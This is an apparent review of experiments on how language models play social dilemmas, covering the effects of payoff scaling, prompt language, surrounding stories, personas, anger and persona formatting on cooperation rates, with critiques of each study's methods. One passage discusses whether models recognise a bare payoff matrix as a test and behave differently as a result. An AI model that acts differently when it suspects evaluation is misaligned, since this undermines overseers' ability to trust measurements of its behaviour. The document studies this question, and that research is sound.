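| 2 | 44.4% | 63.7% | 71.0% | 42.7% | 91.0% |
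| 5 | 42.4% | 68.0% | 69.7% | 41.9% | 85.5% |
| 10 | 43.5% | 63.3% | 75.4% | 42.2% | 87.7% |
| 100 | 40.7% | 66.3% | 73.4% | 39.9% | 65.4% |
| 1000 | 40.1% | 65.3% | 68.2% | 41.1% | 86.5% |

The gap between a model's highest and lowest rate ranges from 8 points for Claude to 64 for Grok. Chance alone would produce some gap even if scale had no effect, so Huynh and colleagues shuffled the scale labels among matched games 10,000 times to see how large that gap would be. About one shuffle in 500 produced a gap as large as Claude's, and none produced gaps as large as those of the other four models.

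An earlier version of the paper tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large at scales 0.1, 1 and 10, and three small open models at six scales from 0.01 to 1000. It concluded that higher stakes make models more cooperative, although cooperation in the small models stopped rising at the largest scales. At scales 0.1, 1 and 10 alone, four of the five newer models also cooperate least at 0.1. Qwen does the opposite. But results across the longer list of scales make "higher stakes" a poor explanation. Gemini cooperates more at 0.01 than at 1000. Between scales 0.1 and 1, Grok's cooperation rate rises from 44% to 82%, falls to 63% and rises to 81%. No sensible attitude to longer prison sentences would produce these swings, and they are too large to be noise, since the 95% intervals extend only about 4 or 5 points either way.

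This pattern doesn't match human behaviour either. In the human experiments that Huynh and colleagues review, even large changes in real money usually affect behaviour modestly, and the effects appear when stakes are large relative to income. Much of the change in the models' behaviour occurs at or below scale 1, and the prison sentences are hypothetical at every scale.

In evolutionary models, the scale of the payoffs does matter. Players copy strategies that earn more, and they copy more reliably when the difference is larger, so multiplying the payoffs speeds up selection. Huynh and colleagues calculated that players who always defect would make up 27% of such a population at scale 0.01 and practically all of it at scale 100. GPT and Grok instead defected less as the payoffs grew. The researchers treat this as a contrast with the theory and not a refutation of it, which seems right, since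 a trained model doesn't change its strategy by imitating players who earn more.

The payoff scale affects the models' choices from the opening move, before there is any history of play to react to. Grok's cooperation rate on that move varies by 76 percentage points across the scales, a difference that can't be the result of early defections leading to later ones.

One weakness is that A always means defecting and B always means cooperating, so some of Gemini's high cooperation could be a preference for the letter B. This affects the cooperation levels in the table more than the changes between payoff scales, because a constant preference would not vary with scale. However, a model might choose its preferred letter more often when the numbers are hard to compare.

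### Misreading a number or valuing it differently

A model might read the payoffs correctly and give less weight to a week in prison than to two years, or it might misread the payoffs. If it misreads them, its cooperation rate is a poor measure of its willingness to cooperate. The results at the two lowest scales, where every payoff in the prompt is 1 or less, suggest that at least some models misread the payoffs.

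At the two lowest payoff scales, the personas have the opposite of their intended effect in all five models. In Claude and Gemini, this reversal occurs only at those scales. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 21 to 23 percentage points less there when told to be cooperative than when told to be selfish, but 16 to 28 points more at the other eight scales. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the difference was −34 and −58 points at the two lowest scales and between +12 and +31 points at the others.

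Mistaking the penalties for rewards would produce this reversal. If the payoffs are read as points to collect, B earns more than A whatever the other player does (10 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 0), but both players earn more if both choose A than if both choose B (6 each instead of 2 each). The game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but A is now the cooperative action. A model that tends to cooperate would choose A, and the software would record a defection.

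Another possibility Huynh and colleagues suggest is that shrinking the payoffs changes their weight relative to the fixed parts of the prompt, such as the story and the persona. This could strengthen or weaken a persona's effect, but it is harder to see why it would reverse the effect. The researchers also consider whether models represent decimals differently from whole numbers. In a small control on Gemini, writing the payoffs with three decimal places instead of two changed cooperation by about 1 point, while moving from scale 0.1 to scale 1 in the same format changed it by almost 10. So trailing zeros are not the cause, though "0.2" may still be harder to interpret than "2".

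The persona effect is reversed in Qwen and Grok at every scale. Qwen cooperated 7% of the time when told to be cooperative and 80% when told to be selfish, so its steady average of 40 to 49% combines two nearly opposite behaviours and doesn't reflect a moderate disposition. To explain the reversal, Huynh and colleagues suggest that the prison story may not make clear whether the prisoner is supposed to cooperate with the partner or the interrogators.

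In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) used FAIRGAME to test GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large in English and Vietnamese, with payoffs scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured option A in Vietnamese at scale 0.1. The researchers concluded that it seemed to misjudge the units and maximise its penalties instead of minimising them.

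That explanation is incomplete, because a player who maximised only its own penalty would choose B, which always carries the longer sentence. A model that mistook years for points would choose A only if it were also cooperative and wanted a high total for both players. This is plausible, especially given the reversed personas in the later study, but it is still inferred from the model's choices. The mistake is easy to make, since the 2025 paper itself at one point ranks the penalties as if 10 were the best outcome.

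A more direct test would be to ask the model, before it plays, which outcome is best for it. Another test, which Huynh and colleagues propose in the 2026 paper but did not run, would describe each outcome only by its rank, with no numbers. If a model's choices switched back and forth when it was given numbers but were consistent when it was given ranks, the numbers would be the likely cause.

### The same game in five languages

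The effect of scale depends heavily on the language of the prompt. For each model and language, this is the gap in percentage points between the highest and lowest cooperation rate across the ten scales of the 2026 experiment:

| Model | English | French | Vietnamese | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.6 | 31.4 | 13.0 | 24.5 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44.9 | 22.6 | 28.9 | 41.4 | 36.0 |
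| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 41.2 | 31.7 | 31.4 | 16.2 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 15.5 | 8.3 | 15.0 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 85.5 | 53.6 | 74.0 | 38.1 | 78.6 |

Each rate behind these gaps comes from only 40 games, so the smallest gaps mean little. The large ones can change the conclusion of a study that tests only one language. As the payoff scale increases from 0.01 to 2, GPT-5.4 Nano's cooperation rate rises from 45% to 90% in English but falls from 75% to 60% in French.

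No language makes models cooperative in general. Of the five languages, Vietnamese produces Claude's lowest cooperation rate at scale 1 (26%) and Grok's highest (99%). Across all combinations of model, language and scale, language alone accounts for 1.5% of the variance in cooperation rates, the pairing of model and language for 17%, and the model alone for 45%. The 45% is some evidence that models differ in ways that persist across translation and rescaling, although a stable preference for the letter B would also contribute to it.

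In 2025, Huynh and colleagues called such language effects "linguistic-cultural priming". The 2026 paper is more careful because its templates differ in meaning across languages. The Arabic and Chinese versions word the objective as maximising a reward, although the numbers are penalties. A model that follows this wording literally is playing the game with A and B swapped. The results therefore apply only to these prompts and can't support a claim about Arabic or Chinese culture, or even about the two languages. The earlier version of the paper reported that native speakers translated the templates and checked them by translating them back, which suggests that this common safeguard is not enough.

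The smaller 2025 experiment has the advantage of comparing only English and Vietnamese. Models that did well in English, with low total penalties, tended to do worse in Vietnamese, and vice versa. In particular, pairs of GPT-4o or Mistral Large players with cooperative personas strongly favoured defection in Vietnamese.

Huynh and colleagues also ran a public goods game in that study. Three players each decided whether to put 10 points into a common pot, which the software multiplied by 1.1, 2 or 2.9 and divided equally. Unlike λ, the multiplier changes the incentives. A player who contributes 10 points gets back 3.7, 6.7 or 9.7 from that contribution, so the player always loses points by contributing, but the loss shrinks from 6.3 points to 0.3. Cooperation rose with the multiplier in both languages, as one might expect from players with some concern for the others.

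It also fell faster in the early rounds in Vietnamese. When told to be cooperative, GPT-4o contributed far more in English than in Vietnamese, while Mistral Large contributed about equally in both. These comparisons are rough, with only 6 to 10 runs per condition, but they show that a language gap can appear in a game with no prison sentences to misread.

Translating a prompt changes at least three things at once. The new language may have different associations in the training text. The translator chooses particular words for the story and the goal, and another translator would choose differently. The model may also understand the rules less well in a language that was less common in its training data. Any of these could lower cooperation in Vietnamese, and researchers can't separate them with only one template per language. Comprehension questions in each language would help check whether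 the model understands the rules. To test the effect of wording, researchers would need several independent translations into the same language. If cooperation differed as much between two Vietnamese versions as between either version and the English, the translator's word choices alone could explain the gap.

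## Experiments that change the story around the same payoffs

Some experimenters replace a prompt's whole story but keep the payoffs, so that two chief executives face the same choice as two friends. This can take a model from never cooperating to almost always cooperating. The effect is harder to interpret than that of swapping letters, because a story can contain information that a sensible player would use.

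### Four games in five settings

Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, crossed four games with five settings. A journal version followed in 2024, and the models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2, an early open model from Meta) are now of historical interest. Every game uses payoffs of 10, 5, 3 and 2 points in a different arrangement. These are the points for one player:

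| Game | Both cooperate | Defects against a cooperator | Cooperates against a defector | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Snowdrift (or Chicken) | 5 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Stag Hunt | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Prisoner's Delight | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Cooperating is dominant in the Prisoner's Delight. In Snowdrift the best reply is to do the opposite of what the other player does.

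The settings were a summit between two heads of state, a meeting between two chief executives, a conference of industry leaders on environmental rules, a talk between teammates competing for a promotion, and a chat between friends looking for a compromise. Each model played each of the 20 combinations 300 times.

Testing every game in every setting lets an experimenter separate their effects. If a model responds only to payoffs, its cooperation rate will vary between games but not between settings. The opposite is true if it responds only to the story. To compare the two influences, Lorè and Heydari fitted a regression that predicts each choice from nine indicators, one for each game and one for each setting. They calculated how much worse the predictions became, on average, when they left out each indicator. By this measure, settings mattered more than games for GPT-3.5, while games mattered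 more for GPT-4 and, by a smaller margin, for LLaMa-2.

The cooperation rates that Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues read off the published charts show how far apart two of the settings were. The business meeting comes first and the friends second:

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Delight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9% → 32% | 13% → 34% | 17% → 34% | 19% → 43% |
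| GPT-4 | 0% → 99% | 0% → 99% | 82% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| LLaMa-2 | 3% → 91% | 14% → 93% | 57% → 100% | 86% → 100% |

GPT-4 could go from 0 to 99% and still count as the model most influenced by the game because it played in broadly similar ways in the other four settings and differently only with friends. The friends indicator ranked second of the nine for GPT-4, but averaging it with four weak ones hides its effect. A low average effect of settings therefore doesn't rule out that one particular story reverses a model's play.

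Outside the friends setting, GPT-4 mostly cooperated when mutual cooperation was worth 10 points and defected when it was worth 5. It therefore treated Snowdrift much like the Prisoner's Dilemma, although mutual defection is the worst outcome in Snowdrift. LLaMa-2 told the four games apart better in three of the settings. GPT-3.5 often failed at simple comparisons. When Lorè and Heydari asked it to explain a defection in the Prisoner's Delight, it wrote that 2 points is more than 3.

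In July 2026 Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues reported that the friendly setting raises cooperation by 0.307, or about 31 percentage points, over the business setting. They ran no models to get this number. They averaged the twelve differences in the table above, which gives about 44 points, and then cut the result by 30% as a deliberately harsh stress test, not as an estimate of how badly they might have misread the charts. Their 95% interval (0.297 to 0.316) covers only chance variation in 300 runs per cell, so it is much too narrow to use as a range for other stories or other models.

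The figure also depends on which settings were chosen. Friends were the most cooperative of the five settings and business was among the least, so the figure is close to the largest that the original experiment could have produced. It is also an average of gaps ranging from 0 to 99 points.

### Stories as information

Treating a friend differently from a rival executive isn't necessarily a mistake. A player can infer from the story what is at stake, which norms apply and, as with the name of a game in the human experiments, what the other player will probably do.

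Lorè and Heydari may also have set different goals in different stories. They write that a setting presents the payoffs as "concrete, contextual goals", and GPT-4's explanations fit this. It wrote that both firms aimed to maximise profit in the business setting, and that the ultimate goal in the friends setting was to benefit the friendship. If the prompts did assign those goals, some of the jump from 0 to 99% comes from GPT-4 following instructions.

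In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, expectations about what the friend will do can't justify cooperation unless the player also values the friend's points or the friendship. GPT-4 claimed that it did, and it even gave the lack of a second meeting as a reason to cooperate.

The Prisoner's Delight gives a cleaner test. Cooperating earns the most for the player and for the pair, whatever the other player does, so a selfish executive and a loyal friend should both cooperate. GPT-3.5 cooperated only 19% of the time in the business setting and 43% of the time with friends. A wish to beat the rival could justify defecting, since a player who defects against a cooperating rival gets 5 points to the rival's 3. But GPT-3.5 made arithmetic mistakes in its explanations, so confusion is more likely. The 24-percentage-point gap between the settings is good evidence that the prompt biased its choices.

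GPT-4 cooperated every time in both versions of the Prisoner's Delight. The story affected its choices only in games where different aims or expectations could change the best action. This is roughly what we would expect if GPT-4 interpreted the payoffs adequately and took its aims from the story.

### Generating thousands of stories

Five handwritten settings are too few to show which features of a story matter, so Robinson and Burden had Llama 3.3 70B write the stories instead. They gave it the payoff matrix, a topic, a type of world (real or imaginary) and a relationship between the two parties. It wrote ten stories at a time because it repeated characters and plots in larger batches. After each batch, it summarised every story in one line, and the next request included those summaries with an instruction to write something different.

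There were 100 stories for each combination of ten topics, two worlds and three relationships, or 6,000 in total. Three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B itself) then chose an action in each story at temperature 0, once with cooperation as option A and once with it as option B.

Both models cooperated most with allies and least with enemies. GPT-4o cooperated with allies 72% of the time, with neutral acquaintances 61% and with enemies 44%. Llama's rates were 54%, 49% and 40%. The story's topic affected Llama even more than the relationship did. It cooperated in 75% of stories about global politics in the twenty-first century and in 26% of stories about sport. Such differences may be reasonable, since tennis players, for example, are supposed to compete.

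The type of world made almost no difference on average, at most 4 points for any model, but it had large effects in particular combinations. In stories about allies in fifth-century politics, GPT-4o cooperated 98% of the time when the setting was real and 37% when it was imaginary. The plots of the real and imaginary stories probably differed as well, because for the real settings the generator had to use historical figures who could plausibly have met. The gap may therefore not be pure bias, even though making a kingdom fictional doesn't change its incentives.

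Some of the stories aren't Prisoner's Dilemmas at all, which is a more basic problem than the missing numbers. In one sample, a Roman and a Persian ruler each choose between building an army and investing in the economy. Building an army is the better choice whatever the other ruler does, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but both get "moderate growth" whether they both arm or both invest, so individual and joint interest don't conflict. In another sample, about Apple and Google, the story includes the exact payoffs as happiness levels, although Robinson and Burden had told the generator to leave them out. Lorè and Heydari gave the numbers, which guarantees the same payoffs in every story but makes it obvious that the task is a game. Robinson and Burden's stories are mostly more realistic, but they don't guarantee the same payoffs.

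Swapping the option labels changed the decision in 15% of stories for Claude and Llama and in 21% for GPT-4o. Cooperation usually fell when it was the second option, and in five combinations of topic, relationship and world, GPT-4o's cooperation rate dropped by more than 30 percentage points. Showing each story both ways keeps this effect from distorting the averages, but a fair number of individual answers still depended on something other than the story.

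Robinson and Burden also trained a simple classifier to predict each choice from the topic, relationship, world and option order. It was right 70 to 74% of the time, compared with 52 to 59% for always guessing a model's more common choice. They suggest that the models' randomness limits how accurate predictions can get. But there is little randomness at temperature 0, so the details of individual stories more likely explain the remaining errors. A classifier that used the text of the story did better, reaching 82% for Llama.

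### Adding payoffs, reordering options and removing the story

Cobben, Huang and colleagues tested much newer models on stories with far higher stakes in *GT-HARMBENCH*, a benchmark first released in February 2026. They started from 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of ways AI could cause harm. GPT-5.1 picked out 604 entries that involve several parties with separate interests, paired each with the games that could describe it, wrote a story for each pairing, and scored the results. The 1,535 stories that passed include 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas, 379 games of Chicken and 317 Stag Hunts. The rest are 180 Coordination games, where any match between the players' choices is equally good, 141 Battles of the Sexes, where both players want to match but prefer different options, and 28 No Conflict games, where one action is best for everybody.

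Each story is about 300 words long and describes the four outcomes without numbers. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, a defence minister must choose between accepting verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and accelerating deployment, while a rival faces the same choice. Accelerating alone is the minister's best outcome and accepting limits alone is the worst. If both accelerate, both are worse off than if both had accepted limits. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended accepting the limits and Grok 4.1 Fast recommended accelerating.

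Cobben and colleagues used a program to check whether the payoffs GPT-5.1 attached to each story fit the intended game, and 99.7% did. This doesn't prove that the prose conveys those payoffs. Two people classified 30 of the stories from the text alone and agreed with each other on 26. This is encouraging, but the sample is small.

The 15 models include versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, most from 2025. Each model answered for both parties separately, and Cobben and colleagues scored the pair of answers. In the Prisoner's Dilemmas, both parties cooperated in 47% of games on average, ranging from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude Opus 4.5. Both defected in 32% of games.

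They then changed the presentation in three ways. One version kept the story and added the numerical payoffs. Across 14 models, equilibrium play in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken rose by 7.7 points, while the share of games with the highest joint payoff fell by 10.6 points. That share fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash and two small models, but hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. Grok 4.1 Fast shifted in the opposite direction.

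Another version shuffled the options in the Coordination games, so the two players could see them in different orders. The models had matched 85% of the time without shuffling, and their match rate fell by 10.5 points on average. It fell by 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by 21 for Qwen3 30B. The drop shows that the models relied on position, but it is weak evidence of a bias. When two players can't talk and every match is equally good, choosing the first option is a sensible rule as long as both see the same order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave this reason in a sample answer.

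The last version removed the story and left a payoff matrix with options called "Action A" and "Action B". This had by far the largest effect on the 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas:

| Model | Both cooperate, story | Both cooperate, bare payoffs | Both defect, story | Both defect, bare payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 0% | 1% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 0% | 9% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 0% | 21% | 100% |
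| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 0% | 53% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 0% | 65% | 93% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 0% | 91% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77% | 0% | 4% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 8% | 6% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 29% | 5% | 30% |

Both players chose the equilibrium in about 91% of the bare games, averaged over the 14 models that Cobben and colleagues could still test. Only GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B were well below that average. Chance can't explain shifts of this size, since 13 models that answered the same sample of stories five times gave their most common answer 92% of the time.

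Llama 3.2 3B's perfect score in the Prisoner's Dilemmas is probably an accident. Without the stories, it never reached the obvious best outcome in the No Conflict games, but its two answers always matched in the Coordination games. Both results are consistent with the model picking the same label or position every time, which happened to mean defection in the Prisoner's Dilemmas. Nearly all of the larger models still solved the No Conflict games, so they did respond to the payoffs.

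### Why bare payoffs produce defection

Removing the story made cooperation collapse only in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is also the only one of these three games where one action is best whatever the other player does. In Chicken, the share of games with the highest joint payoff rose by 2 percentage points on average. In the Stag Hunt, bare payoffs raised the rate at which Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the stag outcome from about 70% to about 90%.

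One explanation is that numbers prompt the model to use textbook reasoning, finding the dominant action and choosing it. Robinson and Burden found that models' choices varied just as much when they identified a story as a Prisoner's Dilemma in their reasoning as when they did not. Those stories mostly lacked numbers, so seeing a payoff matrix may affect a model's choices more than recognising the game.

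The version with both story and numbers helps to measure how much of the effect comes from the numbers. Removing the story raised equilibrium play by about 30 points and lowered the share of games with the highest joint payoff by about 23, averaged equally over the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. Adding numbers to the story moved the same measures by 7.7 and 10.6 points. The numbers therefore account for very roughly a quarter of the first shift and somewhat under half of the second, though the two comparisons don't cover quite the same models.

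A bare matrix may also look like a test, and models may behave differently when they recognize a prompt as one. Cobben and colleagues used a model to search 2,666 reasoning records from ten models for signs of such recognition and found them in nine records (0.34%). The models therefore probably didn't often recognize the stories as tests, at least in their written reasoning. The published check doesn't report bare matrices separately, so it doesn't settle the question for them, though they are where such recognition would be most natural. For half of the models, the judge saw only summaries of the reasoning, and a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

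The remaining explanation is that the stories have moral content that the matrix leaves out. In one story, two psychiatrists choose between honest consent and pressuring patients with cognitive problems to join a drug trial. The payoffs cover only the two doctors, so a model that refuses to pressure patients may be weighing harm to people who aren't in the matrix. Without the story, there are no patients and the model no longer has that reason to cooperate. On this account, Claude Opus 4.5's drop from 98% to 0% could come from one consistent policy of maximising points when only points are at stake and avoiding harm to people otherwise.

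This seems the best explanation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which hardly reacted when numbers were added to the story but stopped cooperating when the story was removed. It fits the GPT-5 family less well, because these models chose the joint optimum less often once numbers were added, even though the patients, civilians and voters were still there. The stories already gave the order of the outcomes, which is enough to identify the dominant action, so the numbers gave a selfish player no new reason to defect. The exact amounts could matter to a player who weighs others' interests, but the GPT-5 models' shift is still the benchmark's best evidence of prompt-induced bias.

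The benchmark can't fully separate moral content from moral vocabulary. In the published samples, the cooperative action has a name like "limit", "enforce" or "report", so a model could score well by choosing whichever word sounds more responsible. Experimenters could test this with stories in which no outsider gets hurt, such as two shops setting their opening hours, or with a bare payoff matrix plus one line about harm to bystanders.

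Cobben and colleagues also found direct evidence that models use information about the other player. They added text to the stories for six models, saying for instance that the other party had promised to act safely or had signed a binding contract to do so. In Chicken, mutual crashes rose from 6% of games to 26% with the promise and 38% with the contract. Each player had learned that the other would swerve, so going straight was its best reply, even though the outcome was terrible when both did so.

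### One vote in two wordings

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, preprint, March 2026) uses prompts with very little story and no friends, firms or armies. People vote for A or B. Anyone who votes A survives, and anyone who votes B dies unless enough others vote B too.

One prompt describes the vote from the individual's side: if you choose A, you survive, and if you choose B and less than 50% of people choose B, you die. The other describes it from the group's side: if more than 50% choose A, those who chose B die, and if more than 50% choose B, everyone survives. The same votes lead to the same outcomes under both prompts, except in an exact tie, which the group wording doesn't cover.

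Wang and Zhang gave each prompt to 82 models from 11 families, 20 times per model. The models chose B in 4.3% of answers to the individual wording and in 68.8% of answers to the group wording. The share rose from 0 to 100% for Mistral models, from 0 to 85% for Llama models and from 9 to 71% for GPT models. For DeepSeek models it rose only from 25 to 35%, a difference that could be due to chance.

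Wang and Zhang call B the cooperative choice, which is debatable. If everyone votes A, everyone survives, so B saves lives only if some people vote B in the first place. The individual wording makes the safety of A explicit. The group wording presents universal survival only as a result of a B majority, so the reader has to work out that a unanimous vote for A has the same result, and many of the models may not have done so.

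The figures for reasoning fit this. The rates for B were 0.3% and 25.4% among answers with a visible reasoning record, and 5.4% and 81.1% among answers without one. The two groups contain different mixes of models, so the difference may not be due to reasoning.

This design answers most of the objection that stories carry information, since the stakes and the relationship between the voters stay the same, but the wording can still affect what voters expect others to do. A voter who reads that a B majority saves everyone may expect others to choose B, which makes B safer and more useful. The individual wording also includes "every living human" in the vote, while the group wording doesn't specify who votes. An experimenter could control for these expectations by stating in both prompts what share of the others will choose B.

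The 3,280 answers are also weaker evidence than the same number of independent answers would be. At a temperature of 0.1, a model's 20 answers to one wording are close to one answer repeated, so the effective sample for each wording is closer to 82 than to 1,640. Wang and Zhang reached all the models through a single outside service, which makes it harder to confirm that each answer came from the model named. They never swapped the option letters, but a constant preference for A or B would affect both prompts equally and couldn't produce the gap. They also tested only one pair of wordings, so the experiment can't establish how much a typical rewording would matter.

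## Experiments that assign a persona or an emotion

A prompt can describe the player as well as the game, for example by telling a model that it is a factory owner, a climate activist or somebody in a rage. The content of such a persona works as an instruction, so a model that changes its play may be obeying. But models don't always obey. In the payoff-scaling experiment, two of them cooperated more when given a selfish persona than when given a cooperative one. If a model plays differently when the same phrases are written as a list instead of a paragraph, the shift is a prompt-induced bias, because the format carries no instruction.

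### Roles that conflict with the payoffs

*When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) tested whether models follow an assigned role or the payoffs when the two conflict. Each game has four players. An industrialist pollutes or produces cleanly, a government regulates or doesn't, an activist campaigns or doesn't, and a citizen buys cheap or green products. Each player chooses once, without seeing the others' choices, so there are 16 possible outcomes.

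In 41 of the 53 scenarios, it is a Nash equilibrium for all four to take the green option. In the other 12, the equilibrium is for nobody to take it, which the researchers call the Tragedy of the Commons. In one of these, a debt crisis, the industrialist gets 9.5 to 15 points for polluting and at most 3 for producing cleanly, whatever the others do.

The experiment crosses two factors. The players either receive a persona or don't, and they either see a table with the payoffs for all 16 outcomes or have to infer the incentives from the story. Four open models from 2024 or earlier played every scenario five times under each combination, with one model taking all four roles. These are the shares of games that ended in an equilibrium:

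| Scenarios and model | Persona, hidden payoffs | Persona, visible payoffs | No persona, hidden payoffs | No persona, visible payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green: Qwen2.5-32B | 89.3% | 74.6% | 96.1% | 16.6% |
| Green: Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 97.6% | 95.6% | 52.7% |
| Green: Mistral-7B | 100% | 90.2% | 98.0% | 50.2% |
| Green: Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 99.5% | 97.6% | 93.2% |
| Tragedy: Qwen2.5-32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |
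| Tragedy: Qwen2.5-7B | 6.7% | 0% | 6.7% | 65.0% |
| Tragedy: Mistral-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tragedy: Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most strikingly, Qwen2.5-32B jumped from 0 to 90% in the Tragedy scenarios with the payoffs visible and the personas removed. Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that personas override explicit incentives.

Some of this is simply obedience to the assigned persona. The activist's persona describes somebody who organises pressure for ambitious climate action, so a model that follows it will campaign. One campaigner is normally enough to break the Tragedy equilibrium, so a rate of 0% doesn't mean that all four players ignored the payoffs. Even if each player independently followed the payoffs 80% of the time, all four would do so in only 41% of games.

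The prompt without a persona instead describes the model as a player in a strategic game and instructs it to choose based on the payoff information. Removing the persona may therefore account for only part of the 90-point jump.

A better comparison would keep the role and add the instruction. One of Manoranjan and Gaikwad's seven wordings of the personas does this, telling each player to maximise its payoff and to use the persona only for style. But they summarise the seven wordings by counting the different outcomes per scenario (2.2 to 2.4 on average), which doesn't show whether the instruction restored equilibrium play. They attribute the variety to the wording rather than to chance, but their significance test doesn't support this because it compares the four models with one another instead of comparing rewordings with repeats of the same wording.

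I would put even less weight on the claim that personas steer models towards the green equilibrium. With personas, over 99% of the equilibria reached were green, but no scenario offered a choice between a green equilibrium and a Tragedy equilibrium, because the two never occur in the same game. Players with personas almost never reached an equilibrium in the Tragedy scenarios, so nearly all the equilibria they reached came from the green ones. The paper also reports that 88.6% of Qwen2.5-32B's equilibria were Tragedies when it played without personas and with visible payoffs. By the paper's own counts, the share can be at most 61%, because 34 of those 88 equilibria came from scenarios in which the Tragedy isn't an equilibrium.

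In the green scenarios, Qwen2.5-32B's equilibrium rate fell from 96.1% to 16.6%, although it should have reached equilibria there too if it had simply started to follow the payoffs. It may have been unable to handle a table of 64 numbers in an answer limited to 256 tokens. Or perhaps a model addressed as a strategic player leans towards whichever option sounds selfish, which would raise the rate in the Tragedy scenarios and lower it in the green ones. Attaching the payoffs to the opposite actions, as Ong did with "cooperate" and "defect", would distinguish between these explanations.

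The models differed a great deal. Both Qwen models changed their play in both kinds of scenario. Mistral lost about half of its equilibria in the green scenarios and gained none in the others. Manoranjan and Gaikwad describe Llama as nearly constant, but only its equilibrium rate was. In the Tragedy scenarios with hidden payoffs, all four Llama players chose green in 45% of games with personas and in 27% without. When payoffs were visible, there were no games in which all four players chose green, for any of the four models, with or without personas. The personas made green play more common, but the payoffs still mattered, so "override" is too strong a word.

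### Anger

An assigned emotion is harder to classify than a role, because it gives no explicit goal. *EAI* (Mozikov, Severin and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024), an early study of this kind, assigned emotions to models before they played bargaining games and repeated games. The emotions changed the models' choices, often in ways that don't match human reactions, and even a positive emotion sometimes reduced cooperation. In an earlier version of the work, which tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, GPT-4 mostly played the same way whatever emotion the prompt assigned, but anger could disrupt this consistency.

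Whether an instruction to be angry biases a model's choices depends on what anger means for the player's aims. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 10 points and the other accepts or rejects. Rejection leaves both with nothing, so a responder who cares only about points should accept an offer of 2. But suppose the responder is angry with the proposer and counts each point the proposer gets as a loss of *a* points. Accepting is then worth 2 − 8*a*, so rejecting is better when *a* is greater than 1/4. A model that rejects the offer after being told to be angry may be playing the assigned role well.

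In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, this kind of anger only adds to the reasons to defect. Like a selfish persona, it can reduce cooperation in a model that would otherwise cooperate out of concern for the other player.

Anger at the other player gives a model a reason to hurt that player, so a drop in cooperation is better evidence of bias when the prompt attributes the anger to something unrelated, such as a traffic jam. This evidence still isn't conclusive, because the model may reasonably interpret the instruction as a request to act the way irritable people act.

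### The same persona as prose, list and table

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, May 2026) reports the most informative experiment on format. The experiment uses a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 points, and 30 runs per condition. The persona is a strategic participant who wants to maximise its long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit in the opponent's play, adapts to gain an advantage and stays competitive.

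The researchers wrote this persona as two sentences of prose, four bullet points, and a table with rows such as "Goal" and "Style". When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less with the bullets than with the prose. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2.

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, gave fuller figures in October. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with the prose persona and 23.0% with the bullets, a gap of 75.2 points with a 95% interval from 62 to 88. These are the changes in cooperation for all three pairs of formats, in percentage points:

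| Change of format | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose to bullets | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
| Prose to table | −1.2 | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |
| Bullets to table | +74.0 | +63.3 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

The prose and the bullets differ slightly in content. The prose mentions staying competitive only at the end of a sentence, while the list makes it a separate command, "Stay strategic and competitive", and gives it the same weight as maximising the payoff. A player who takes this as an order to beat the opponent should defect.

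The table helps check this because it contains that command word for word, and GPT-5.2 still cooperated about 97% of the time when given the table. The two formats share nearly all their phrases, so the 74-point gap between them is the best evidence that layout itself matters. They don't match perfectly, though, because the table lists competitiveness under "Style", which may make it sound less important.

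No format consistently produced more cooperation across models. For Gemini, the bullets and the table gave equivalent results and the prose differed from both, while for GPT-5.2 the bullets differed from the other two.

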